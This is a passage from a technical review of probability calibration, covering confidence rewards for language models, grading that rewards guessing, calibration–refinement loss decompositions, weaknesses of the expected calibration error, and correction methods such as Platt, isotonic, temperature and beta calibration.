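Doubling the squared error makes a wrong answer with a confidence of 0 the better choice whenever the chance of being right is below 50%. With log loss, the threshold is about 65%. Consistent with this, accuracy fell most, in relative terms, on the hard questions, and some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Doubling the squared error barely reduced accuracy on one set of mathematics problems but reduced it to almost zero on another.

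The reward of Damani and colleagues passed this test, but Ma and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy somewhat. On the 2024 AIME, which has only 30 problems, their model scored 32.8% when trained with this reward and 40.0% when trained with the correctness reward. Over five test sets the gap was smaller, 56.5% against 57.4%, though the correctness-trained model reached 60.4% when it didn't have to state a confidence. They argue that in an overconfident model, the goals of accuracy and calibration push the weights in opposing directions, because changes that raise accuracy tend to raise confidence as well.

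Their own method applies the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer tokens, and a confidence reward only to the stated-confidence tokens. It reached 60.8% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.128. The calibration error for the method of Damani and colleagues was 0.139, so the gain was mainly in accuracy.

The confidence reward in this method is minus the absolute distance between the stated confidence and a target that mixes the response's own result with its group's success rate. Tan and colleagues point out that such a reward isn't proper. Suppose 70% of responses to a question are right, the model can't tell which, and the two parts of the target have equal weight. The target is then 0.85 for right responses and 0.35 for wrong ones, so the model earns the most on average by stating 0.85, which is overconfident.

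Other papers change what the stated confidence is trained to match. *CALIBER* (2026) trains the model to state its confidence both before and after reasoning, using squared error for each. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) takes its targets partly from success rates over repeated samples, which are less noisy than a single right or wrong result.

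### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues trace part of the problem to the tests that developers use to compare models. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". An answer with a 5% chance of being right then earns 0.05 points on average, so guessing always scores better on average than abstaining. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth could give partial credit, but might still rate "I don't know" below an answer judged fair despite containing invented facts.

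"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in a test's instructions, then giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t / (1 − t) for a wrong answer. With t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, so an answer with probability p of being right earns p − 9(1 − p) on average, which is positive only if p is above 0.9. A model could then do well at every threshold by abstaining whenever its chance of being right is below t. The paper recommends using this scoring in the main tests, because adding a few separate tests of honesty would have little effect while many others reward guessing.

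The argument shows which behaviour earns the highest score, but not how much of the overconfidence in current models comes from grading. Measuring that would require training similar models under both rules. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) presents a version of the argument.

Tan and colleagues connect this proposal to rewards for stated confidence. A model that states a confidence q would answer in every test with a threshold t below q and abstain in the others. Averaging its scores over all thresholds, with weight 2(1 − t), gives 1 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one. Damani and colleagues used this same reward.

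## How sharpness differs from calibration, and how calibration is measured

Predictions near 0 and 1 are sharp whether or not they are right. Four invented forecasters show how sharpness, calibration and loss can come apart. Half of their cases have a true probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1:

| Forecaster | Predictions | Squared error | Log loss | Exponential loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.090 | 0.325 | 0.60 |
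| Constant | always 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.693 | 1.00 |
| Overconfident | 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.098 | 0.470 | 1.09 |
| Underconfident | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.130 | 0.441 | 0.74 |

These are expected values. For example, when the true probability is 0.9 and the prediction is 0.7, the expected squared error is 0.9 × 0.3² + 0.1 × 0.7² = 0.130. The other half of the cases gives the same result by symmetry.

The overconfident forecaster is the sharpest of the four but isn't calibrated, since only 90% of the cases with a prediction of 0.99 are positive. The constant forecaster is calibrated, because half of all cases are positive, but its predictions don't distinguish positive cases from negative ones.

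Squared error penalises overconfidence less than underconfidence, but log loss penalises it more. One in ten of the overconfident forecaster's predictions favours the wrong class. Each of these mistakes has a log loss of 4.61, and they account for nearly all of the average of 0.470. Under exponential loss, the same mistakes give the overconfident forecaster a higher average loss than even the constant one. The choice between an overtrained network and the vote shares of boosted trees could therefore depend on the loss used to compare them.

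### Splitting the loss into calibration and refinement

Take all cases that have the same prediction q, and let c be the share of them that are positive. Their average squared error is

c(1 − q)² + (1 − c)q² = (q − c)² + c(1 − c)

Both sides multiply out to q² − 2cq + c. The average of (q − c)² over all cases is the calibration error, and the average of c(1 − c) is the refinement error. Changing each prediction q to c removes the calibration error. The refinement error doesn't contain q, so changing q can't lower it. It is 0 if cases with the same prediction always belong to the same class, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 if every such group is split evenly between the two classes.

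Log loss splits in the same way, with different formulas for the two parts:

| Forecaster | Squared error: calibration | Squared error: refinement | Log loss: calibration | Log loss: refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.325 |
| Constant | 0 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Overconfident | 0.008 | 0.090 | 0.144 | 0.325 |
| Underconfident | 0.040 | 0.090 | 0.116 | 0.325 |

The ideal, overconfident and underconfident forecasters have the same refinement error because they separate the two kinds of case equally well and differ only in the probabilities they assign to each kind.

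Frederick Sanders published the two-part split of squared error in 1963, and Allan Murphy published a three-part version in 1973, both for weather forecasts. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, derived it for every strictly proper loss and any finite number of classes. Let s(q, c) be the expected loss of predicting q when the positive share is c. Subtracting and adding s(c, c) gives

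s(q, c) = [s(q, c) − s(c, c)] + s(c, c)

The part in brackets is the calibration error. It can't be negative under a proper loss, because no prediction does better on average than the true share c. With an improper loss, it could be negative, and replacing a prediction with c could then increase the loss. The remaining term, s(c, c), is the refinement error. For log loss, the calibration error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between c and q, and the refinement error is the entropy of c.

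Murphy's version splits the refinement error again. If b is the base rate, then

average of c(1 − c) = b(1 − b) − average of (c − b)²

The term b(1 − b) is the squared error of always predicting the base rate, and it doesn't depend on the forecaster. The last term, the resolution, measures how far the observed frequencies for different predictions lie from the base rate. For the ideal forecaster, the equation is 0.09 = 0.25 − 0.16.

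Some papers call the resolution "sharpness", but unlike sharpness in the usual sense, it depends on the outcomes. If we measure sharpness as the average of (q − b)², the two can differ widely:

| Forecaster | Sharpness | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfident | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Underconfident | 0.04 | 0.16 |

A histogram of predictions shows sharpness but not resolution. Like the underconfident forecaster's predictions, the boosted trees' vote shares in the 2005 comparison had little sharpness but high resolution, so Platt scaling could turn them into some of the best probabilities in the study.

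### Sharpness subject to calibration

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, used a simulation to show why checking calibration isn't enough to find the best forecaster. In each of 10,000 rounds, they drew a number μ from a standard normal distribution, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation 1. An ideal forecaster knew μ and predicted the exact distribution that the outcome was drawn from. A "climatological" forecaster ignored μ and always predicted the long-run distribution of outcomes, which has a standard deviation of 1.41. Two more forecasters knew μ but added errors to their forecasts.

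A common check is a histogram of where the outcomes fell within the predicted distributions. It should be flat for a calibrated forecaster, and it was essentially flat for all four forecasters. Gneiting and colleagues therefore proposed choosing among forecasters by maximising sharpness subject to calibration. In the simulation, this favours the ideal forecaster over the climatological one, whose distributions are wider.

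For yes-or-no events, the principle follows from the split of the squared error. A calibrated forecaster has c equal to q, so its squared error is b(1 − b) minus its sharpness. When two calibrated forecasters predict the same cases, the sharper one has the lower squared error. Silva Filho and colleagues trace a similar rule to Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg, who wrote in 1983 that forecasters should minimise refinement loss subject to calibration.

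Maximising sharpness without requiring calibration would favour a forecaster who only ever predicts 0 or 1. Judging by calibration alone would favour a forecaster who always predicts the base rate. In the benchmark by Manokhin and Grønhaug, a constant predictor ranked best of 21 classifiers on a calibration index.

The principle also doesn't provide a way to rank forecasters who aren't calibrated. Bröcker points out that a proper loss may rank either of two such forecasters higher, even if one has all the other's information. The overconfident and underconfident forecasters have the same information, but squared error and log loss rank them in opposite orders.

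### Two minima during training

Early stopping selects the version of a model with the lowest held-out loss. Since that loss is the sum of calibration error and refinement error, the chosen version may minimize neither. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, plotted the two errors separately while they trained an 18-layer ResNet on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Calibration error reached its minimum first, then total loss, then refinement error. They left out weight decay for this plot, which exaggerates the effect.

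The network probably becomes overconfident because its scores keep growing on separable data, while it may still be learning to separate the classes better.

To measure the two errors, they proved that the refinement error equals the lowest expected loss that any relabelling of the predictions can reach. The calibration error is the amount by which the best relabelling lowers the loss. On a finite set of held-out cases, an unrestricted relabelling would simply memorise the outcomes, so they allow only temperature scaling, with its single fitted number. Their procedure has three steps:

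1. After each epoch, fit the temperature on the validation set and record the log loss after scaling.
2. Keep the network from the epoch where this scaled loss was lowest.
3. Apply temperature scaling to that network.

Training then only has to reduce refinement error, and the correction afterwards reduces calibration error. In a simple theoretical model, with a linear classifier and two equally common, normally distributed classes, the two errors separate exactly. The refinement error depends only on the direction of the weight vector, and the calibration error is zero when the vector has the right length, which temperature scaling can adjust without changing the direction.

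Soudry and colleagues trained a network for 4,000 epochs, and its classifications kept improving while its probabilities got worse. A developer could keep a late version of the network for its better decision boundary, then shrink its scores to improve the probabilities.

Berta and colleagues trained two kinds of network ten times on each of three image datasets. The table compares epochs chosen by the ordinary validation loss with epochs chosen by the scaled loss. Both columns give the test log loss after temperature scaling, so they differ only in the choice of epoch:

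| Data and network | Chosen by ordinary loss | Chosen by scaled loss |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.161 | 0.154 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 0.123 | 0.120 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 1.015 | 0.983 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 0.798 | 0.771 |
| House numbers, ResNet-18 | 0.120 | 0.119 |
| House numbers, Wide ResNet | 0.109 | 0.109 |

The gains are modest, from zero to about 4%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy also rose by about half a percentage point. Choosing the epoch by accuracy, a simpler stand-in for refinement, gave slightly higher losses in every row.

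Berta and colleagues also tested XGBoost and two kinds of neural network on 196 tabular datasets. On most of the 65 datasets with at least 10,000 cases, the scaled loss worked better for choosing both when to stop training and which settings to use. On smaller datasets, the results were too noisy to favour either criterion. The advantage seemed to appear once the validation set had about 1,600 cases, and the researchers warn that the scaled loss can overfit smaller validation sets.

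With default settings, training stopped earliest on average when log loss was the stopping measure. It stopped later with squared error and late with accuracy. This is consistent with log loss penalizing confident mistakes more heavily.

In a theoretical analysis of logistic regression with a penalty on the weights, Berta and colleagues found that calibration error usually reaches its minimum before refinement error when most attributes are about equally informative, but refinement error tends to reach its minimum first when only a few are informative. Choosing the penalty by refinement error lowered the final log loss by 2% in their main example and by up to 25% where the two minima were far apart.

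### The expected calibration error and its bins

The split of the loss assumes that we know c, the share of positives for each prediction. Most models give nearly every case its own prediction, so a test set contains only one outcome for each, and that outcome is 0 or 1. Reliability diagrams and the expected calibration error get around this by grouping similar predictions into bins. With n cases in total, the formula is

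ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |o_b − m_b|

where n_b is the number of cases in bin b, o_b is their observed frequency and m_b is their mean prediction.

In the background section's invented example, the three bins below 0.5 hold 10%, 20% and 20% of the cases and have gaps of 0.23, 0.25 and 0.12. They contribute 0.1 × 0.23 + 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.097. The three bins above 0.5 contribute the same amount, so the ECE is 0.194. Merging bins changes the result, although the predictions and outcomes stay the same:

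| Bins | ECE |
|---|---|
| Six, each 0.1 wide | 0.194 |
| Three, each 0.2 wide | 0.146 |
| Two, divided at 0.5 | 0.194 |
| One | 0 |

With three bins, the middle one runs from 0.4 to 0.6. It combines predictions that are 0.12 too high with an equal number that are 0.12 too low, so the errors cancel. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) lists two weaknesses of binning, which are that it hides opposite errors like these and that it is subject to sampling error.

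Cancellation matters for both patterns compared here. An underconfident binary model's predictions are typically too high just below 0.5 and too low just above it. If the bins have equal widths and their number is odd, such as the common choice of 15, the middle bin straddles 0.5, so these opposite errors cancel and hide part of the miscalibration where vote shares cluster.

Averaging within the outermost bin can hide errors in predictions near 1. Suppose half the cases in the bin from 0.9 to 1 have a prediction of 0.92 and an observed frequency of 0.95, and the other half have a prediction of 0.999 and an observed frequency of 0.969. The mean prediction and the observed frequency for the whole bin are both 0.9595, so the gap is 0, even though the cases predicted at 0.999 have 31 exceptions per thousand instead of the expected one. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating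 Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) describes an alternative in which bins hold equal numbers of cases instead of having equal widths. For a model with many predictions near 1, this makes the bins there narrower, so errors are less likely to cancel out.

### Chance errors in small test sets

Narrow bins reduce cancellation but leave fewer cases in each. Even if a model is perfectly calibrated, the observed frequencies differ from the predictions by chance. The ECE adds up the absolute values of these differences, so chance always pushes it upwards. For a bin with a true frequency of p, the expected gap is roughly

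0.8 × √(p(1 − p) / n_b)

For a perfectly calibrated model whose predictions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, this gives:

| Test cases | Bins | Expected ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.10 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.003 |

An ECE of 0.02 or 0.03 on a small test set may therefore be due to chance. In bins with the same number of predictions, the chance error is about five times as large at a frequency of 0.5 as at 0.99, so chance alone can make a model with moderate predictions look worse calibrated than one with extreme predictions.

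*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves that a version of the ECE with squared gaps has a similar bias, which becomes negligible only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of cases. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction in Multimodal Clinical Condition* (2026) addresses this by repeating its measurements with different numbers of bins. The overall ECE changed moderately, but the error for the positive class stayed well above the error for the negative class each time, so the binning didn't cause that difference.

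Despite these weaknesses, the ECE is still by far the most common measure of calibration in the literature, according to *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024).

### Letting the data choose the bins

Reliability diagrams, like the ECE, are sensitive to the number of bins. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) plotted 86 forecasts of rain for Niamey, the capital of Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 bins of equal width. The three diagrams looked drastically different, and the one with 10 bins had a spike at about 0.25 caused by a bin with few forecasts.

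Their alternative, called CORP, chooses the bins with isotonic regression, which assumes that the true frequency never falls as the prediction rises. The algorithm sorts the cases by prediction and starts with each outcome as a separate block. Whenever a block has a higher average than the next one, the algorithm merges the two, until the averages no longer fall from one block to the next.

Suppose eight cases have predictions of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and outcomes of 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 and 1. The positive case at 0.2 comes before two negative ones, so these three merge into a block with an average of 1/3. The negative case at 0.8 follows two positive ones, and those three merge into a block with an average of 2/3. The finished diagram has four levels:

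| Predictions | Estimated frequency |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.33 |
| 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 1 |

CORP doesn't require the user to choose bins, so two people with the same data get the same diagram. In simulations by Dimitriadis and colleagues, its estimated frequencies were closer to the true ones than those of any binning rule they tried, at every sample size. They also add bands that show how far a calibrated model's curve would stray from the diagonal by chance. CORP assumes that the true frequency never falls as the predicted probability rises, so it flattens any real dip.

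The method also gives an exact split of any proper loss into three parts. Miscalibration is the loss of the original forecasts minus the loss after replacing them with the isotonic estimates. Discrimination is the loss of the base rate minus the loss of the isotonic estimates. Uncertainty is the loss of the base rate itself. The squared error equals miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty. For Niamey, the values were:

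| Forecast | Squared error | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather model ensemble | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.244 |
| Ensemble after statistical correction | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.244 |
| Climatology | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.244 |
| Logistic model | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.244 |

The 52-run ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts had a higher squared error than a constant forecast of the base rate would have had, because it was poorly calibrated. It still distinguished wet days from dry ones better than climatology, a reference forecast based on past weather. Statistical correction removed most of the miscalibration but also some of the discrimination. With only 86 forecasts, part of each miscalibration value must be due to chance, because isotonic estimates fitted to the same outcomes can never have a higher loss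 than the original forecasts.

### How far a model is from calibration

Another weakness of the ECE is that a tiny change in the predictions can change it greatly, however large the test set. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two equally common cases, one always negative and one always positive. Predicting 0.5 for both is perfectly calibrated. If the predictions change to 0.499 for the negative case and 0.501 for the positive one, the ECE without bins jumps from 0 to 0.499, because each prediction now applies to only one case and misses its outcome by 0.499.

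With bins of equal width, the result depends on whether the number of bins is odd or even. If it is odd, both predictions fall in the middle bin, where their errors cancel, and the ECE is 0. If it is even, a bin boundary at 0.5 separates them, and the ECE is 0.499. Błasiok and colleagues also cite two studies of real networks, one of them by Minderer and colleagues, in which the number of bins changed which of two models appeared better calibrated.

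They propose a definition that avoids the jump. The distance from calibration is the smallest average change to the predictions that would make the model perfectly calibrated. In the example, moving both predictions to 0.5 is enough, so the distance is 0.001. The various measures give:

| Measure | Predictions 0.5 and 0.5 | Predictions 0.499 and 0.501 |
|---|---|---|
| ECE without bins | 0 | 0.499 |
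| ECE, odd number of bins | 0 | 0 |
| ECE, even number of bins | 0 | 0.499 |
| Calibration part of the squared error | 0 | 0.249 |
| Distance from calibration | 0 | 0.001 |
| Smooth ECE | 0 | 0.02 |

The large values in this table reflect a possible gain. Predictions of 0.499 and 0.501 separate the classes perfectly, so relabelling them as 0 and 1 would remove the whole loss. The calibration part of the squared error measures this gain. The distance from calibration measures how misleading the predictions are as they stand, and it is small here because the positive class occurs about half the time, as someone who reads both predictions as "about 50%" would expect. Predictions can therefore be close to calibrated and still contain a lot of unused information.

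*Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) proves that calculating the distance exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm is fast on all large problems. The number of test cases needed to estimate it also grows with the number of possible inputs. Błasiok and colleagues therefore look for measures that require only the predictions and outcomes and that stay within fixed powers of the distance. They prove that no such measure can track the distance more closely than to within a square, which roughly means that distances of 0.01 and 0.1 may be indistinguishable. The smooth calibration error S from the section on loss functions reaches this limit, as does a version of binning with random bin widths and positions.

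For people who want to keep ordinary bins, they recommend shifting all the boundaries by a random amount and adding the average bin width to the resulting ECE. In the example with bins 0.1 wide, a boundary falls between 0.499 and 0.501 in 2% of shifts. The average ECE is therefore about 0.01, and adding the bin width gives 0.11. That total is much larger than the true distance of 0.001, but it is a safe upper limit and doesn't jump when the predictions change slightly.

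### Smooth ECE

Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, replace the bins with a moving average. For each case, the residual is the outcome minus the prediction. The method spreads each residual over nearby predictions with a bell-shaped weight, adds up the results at every point of the scale, and averages the absolute values of these sums. Lane notes that the bell curve reflects at 0 and 1, so no weight falls outside the scale. This matters for models with many predictions near the ends.

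The width of the bell curve plays the role of the bin width. The method uses a simple search to set this width equal to the smooth ECE itself, so the user doesn't have to choose it. The smaller the calibration error, the finer the average needed to detect it.

In the two-case example, the residuals are −0.499 and 0.499, at points only 0.002 apart. The residuals nearly cancel when the width is much larger than 0.002. The width and the error are equal at about 0.02. Because the error changes gradually with the predictions, a tiny change to a model can't make it appear badly calibrated.

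Sharpness still needs to be checked when using smooth ECE. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) applied smooth ECE to several corrections of an image network's output and found two of them hard to compare because the resulting plots don't measure sharpness. The paper proposes diagrams that show both calibration and sharpness.

*V-ECE* (2026) instead fits a correction on separate data. For the ordinary ECE, it uses this correction only to decide whether each prediction is too high or too low. It then averages the residuals (outcome minus prediction) over the test cases, adding those where the prediction seems too low and subtracting those where it seems too high. If all these decisions are right, the estimate has no bias, even if the correction gets the size of every error wrong. A wrong decision subtracts an error that should have been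 added, so the estimate is too low on average, whereas chance makes the binned ECE too high.

### Several classes

With more than two classes, "calibrated" can have more than one meaning. Top-class calibration requires only that confidence in the predicted class match accuracy. Full calibration, as Berta and colleagues define it in their 2026 benchmark, requires each class's predicted probability to match how often that class occurs among cases with the same predicted probabilities for all classes.

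Suppose a model assigns each of 100 images the probabilities 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.1 for fox, and the images show 60 cats, 10 dogs and 30 foxes. Its top-class calibration is perfect because its probability for cat, the predicted class, matches the share of cats, but its probabilities for dog and fox are far off. A user who only wants the most likely class and its reliability wouldn't notice the error, but someone for whom missing a fox is a serious mistake would.

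Even with two classes, measuring calibration only for the top class can hide errors. For example, a model might predict 0.8 for one group of cases, of which 90% are positive, and 0.2 for an equally large group, of which 30% are positive. Every prediction is too low by 0.1. However, the model's confidence in its top class is always 80%, and that class is correct for 90% of the first group and 70% of the second. Its average accuracy is therefore also 80%, so the measurement shows no error.

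Guo and colleagues and later researchers mostly measured top-class calibration error in image networks. This measure shows whether a network is overconfident in its chosen class, but not whether its other probabilities are right.

Full calibration is much harder to measure. Ten class probabilities rounded to tenths can form 92,378 combinations, but the CIFAR-10 test set has only 10,000 images, so most combinations would have no images. This is one reason Berta and colleagues turn to proper losses, which use the whole set of probabilities without bins. Their 2025 paper estimates calibration error from the fall in loss after a correction, and their 2026 benchmark ranks corrections by the same kind of improvement.

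That benchmark also shows how the ECE can mislead. Corrections that sort predictions into bins did well on an ECE with 15 bins but often made the squared error worse. Replacing all predictions in a bin with one value removes the gaps that the ECE measures but discards the differences between cases in the bin, which raises the refinement error.

### Calibration within subgroups

A model can be calibrated on average but wrong for every identifiable group. Suppose it predicts a 30% risk of disease for 500 patients at each of two hospitals, and 40% of the patients at the first hospital have the disease, compared with 20% at the second. Overall, 30% of the patients are ill, so the model is calibrated and its point on a reliability diagram lies on the diagonal, even though the predicted risk is too low for the first hospital and too high for the second.

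Relabelling can't correct this because it uses only the prediction, which is the same for all 1,000 patients. The problem is therefore part of the refinement error. The squared error is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Separate predictions of 0.4 and 0.2 would lower it to 0.20, the average of 0.24 and 0.16. The difference of 0.01 is the grouping loss, which arises when a model gives the same prediction to cases with different true probabilities. Berta and colleagues (2025) describe the refinement error as the sum of this grouping loss and an irreducible loss, which remains even if the model predicts every true probability exactly.

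The constant forecaster at the start of this section is an extreme example. It has no calibration error, but its forecast differs from the true probability by 0.4 in every case. Its squared error of 0.25 consists of 0.16 grouping loss and 0.09 irreducible error.

Multicalibration would require the model to be calibrated at each hospital and within each age group and sex. Researchers introduced it as a standard of fairness, because a model that is calibrated only on average can overstate the risk for one group and understate it for another. Checking it takes far more data than checking average calibration. For a perfectly calibrated model with predictions spread evenly over ten bins, chance alone produces an ECE of about 0.03 with 1,000 patients, but about 0.10 in a subgroup of 100.

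## Correcting predicted probabilities

A correction converts a trained model's output into a better probability without changing the model, so the same methods work for boosted trees, neural networks and other classifiers. The methods differ mainly in the curves they can fit and in how many labelled cases they need.

### Why correction needs new cases

Models usually do better on their training cases than on new ones. Suppose a model has partly memorised its training cases, so that 99% of those with a prediction of 0.95 are positive, but only 85% of new cases with that prediction are. A correction fitted to the training cases would raise 0.95 to 0.99 instead of lowering it to 0.85. As the background section explained, such a correction becomes a jump from 0 to 1 on separable training data.

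The simplest remedy is to keep a calibration set out of training, but this leaves fewer cases for the model. Cross-validation avoids this problem. In their companion paper on boosting, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana split the data into three parts, trained on two at a time and predicted the third. They then fitted one correction to all three sets of predictions together. In *Beyond sigmoids*, Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017) also used three parts, but corrected each of the three models separately and averaged the results.

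### Platt scaling

Platt (1999) wanted probabilities from support vector machines, so he trained the machine first and then fitted a sigmoid to its outputs. For an output f, the corrected probability is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(af + c)))

The log-odds are therefore af + c. The slope a sets the curve's steepness, and c shifts it left or right. Fitting means choosing the a and c that give the lowest log loss on the calibration cases, which amounts to logistic regression with a single attribute. *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, by Lin, Lin and Weng, gives an improved fitting algorithm that avoids numerical difficulties.

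A small calibration set may happen to be separable, and the best slope would then be infinite. Platt scaling prevents this by softening the labels. With N₊ positive and N₋ negative calibration cases, the targets are

(N₊ + 1) / (N₊ + 2) for positive cases and 1 / (N₋ + 2) for negative ones.

The targets are 0.83 and 0.17 with four cases of each class, and 0.998 and 0.002 with 500 of each, so they approach 1 and 0 as the data grow.

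Kull and colleagues show that the logistic curve has exactly the right shape if the outputs are normally distributed in each class, with the same variance in both. Its slope should then be the distance between the two class means divided by the variance. Suppose a boosted model's vote shares average 0.6 for positive cases and 0.4 for negative ones, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each class. The slope is 0.2 / 0.01 = 20, and if the classes are equally common, a vote share of 0.6 becomes a probability of 0.88.

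### The logistic correction has a fixed slope

AdaBoost's logistic correction belongs to the same family of curves. With vote share f and total vote weight S, the score F is 2Sf − S, and the correction takes 2F as the log-odds:

log-odds = 4Sf − 2S

This is Platt scaling with a = 4S and c = −2S. Training fixes both numbers, whereas Platt scaling chooses them on held-out cases.

The right slope depends on how well the vote shares separate the two classes in new cases, but S grows with every round whether or not that separation improves. In the earlier example of 100 rounds, the fixed slope of 169 turned a vote share of 0.55 into a probability of 0.9998. If Platt scaling fitted a slope of 15 to held-out cases, it would turn the same vote share into 0.68.

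Both curves are steeper than the uncorrected vote share. Near the middle of the scale, raising the vote share by 0.01 raises the probability by about 0.04 with a slope of 15 and by about 0.4 with a slope of 169. The raw vote share is therefore too flat and the fixed correction too steep, but Platt scaling can fit any slope between them. This is why Platt scaling worked for the boosted full trees in the companion paper, where the fixed correction had made them worse. For boosted stumps the two corrections did about equally well, so 4S must have been close to a suitable slope.

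Scikit-learn's AdaBoost uses the same curve with S set to 1, so its slope is always 4. Kull and colleagues compared this version with the logistic correction, using 200 stumps for each. On a heart-disease dataset, scikit-learn's probabilities clustered near 0.5, while the logistically corrected ones clustered near 0 and 1.

### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression, which sets the bins of CORP diagrams, can also correct predictions. It fits the curve with the lowest squared error on the calibration cases, among all curves that never fall as the model's output rises. The merging procedure from the previous section, called the pair-adjacent violators algorithm, finds this curve.

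The following table works through eight invented calibration cases. The last row gives the result of Platt scaling with softened targets on the same cases:

| Vote share | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| First merge | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second merge | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
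| Third merge | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Platt scaling | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

The first two merges each average a positive case with the negative one after it. The second merge creates a new violation because the case at 0.53 still has a value of 1, so the third merge averages that case with the two after it.

The finished curve gives a probability of 0 to cases with low vote shares and 1 to those with high ones, based on two cases at one end and one at the other. A single exception among new cases would have an infinite log loss. Platt scaling barely changes the predictions, because eight cases are too few to justify a steep curve. Its slope is 5.1, but would be 8.3 with targets of 0 and 1 instead of the softened ones.

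### Temperature scaling

With two classes, temperature scaling divides the log-odds by the fitted temperature T:

corrected log-odds = log(p / (1 − p)) / T

A temperature above 1 moves predictions towards 0.5, and one below 1 moves them towards 0 or 1. In the previous section's comparison of four forecasters, the correct probability was 0.9. The overconfident forecaster predicted 0.99, which a temperature of 2.09 corrects, and the underconfident one predicted 0.7, which a temperature of 0.39 corrects.

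The class with the highest score stays the same for any number of classes, so accuracy can't change. But a single number can't correct predictions that are all too high or all too low, and for two classes a prediction of 0.5 stays at 0.5.

In *Clustered Calibration*, Lavi, Shapira and Rappoport (2025) trained boosted trees with XGBoost on six tabular datasets. The average log loss was 0.376 without correction, 0.346 with temperature scaling and 0.300 with Platt scaling. They applied Platt scaling to the log-odds, so for two classes it differs from temperature scaling mainly by the added shift c.

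### Beta calibration

Applying Platt scaling to probabilities distorts predictions that are already correct, as it did with the neural networks in the 2005 comparison. If a model is perfectly calibrated and its predictions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the logistic curve with the lowest log loss has a slope of about 5.2 and changes a correct prediction of 0.99 to 0.93.

Kull and colleagues designed beta calibration to avoid this. They replaced the normal distributions behind Platt scaling with beta distributions, which are confined to the range from 0 to 1. The result is

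corrected log-odds = a log p − b log(1 − p) + c

Any logistic regression program can fit a, b and c, with log p and −log(1 − p) as the two inputs. If a = b = 1 and c = 0, the predictions don't change. If a and b are equal, the formula becomes Platt scaling on the log-odds.

Beta calibration can undo a known error in naive Bayes. If the model counts one piece of evidence k times, its log-odds are k times too large, and setting a = b = 1/k corrects them exactly. In the earlier example, two duplicate attributes produced a probability of 0.94, and setting a = b = ½ restores the correct 0.80.

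Unequal values of a and b correct predictions near 0 and near 1 differently. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 0, a prediction of 0.01 stays at 0.01, but 0.99 becomes 0.91. This suits a model that is overconfident about only one class.

Kull and colleagues tested the methods on 41 datasets. The table gives the log loss of logistically corrected AdaBoost on three of them, before and after a further correction:

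| Dataset | Cases | No further correction | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression | Beta calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 208 | 0.941 | 0.440 | 0.486 | 0.404 |
| Spambase | 4,601 | 0.162 | 0.167 | 0.173 | 0.162 |
| Landsat | 6,435 | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.043 | 0.040 |

On the sonar data, the uncorrected model did worse than a constant prediction of 0.5, which has a log loss of 0.693, and every correction improved it greatly. On the other two datasets, the model was already good, and only beta calibration did not make it worse. Across all 41 datasets, Platt scaling raised the log loss on 14, isotonic regression on 18 and beta calibration on one, though some of these increases were tiny.

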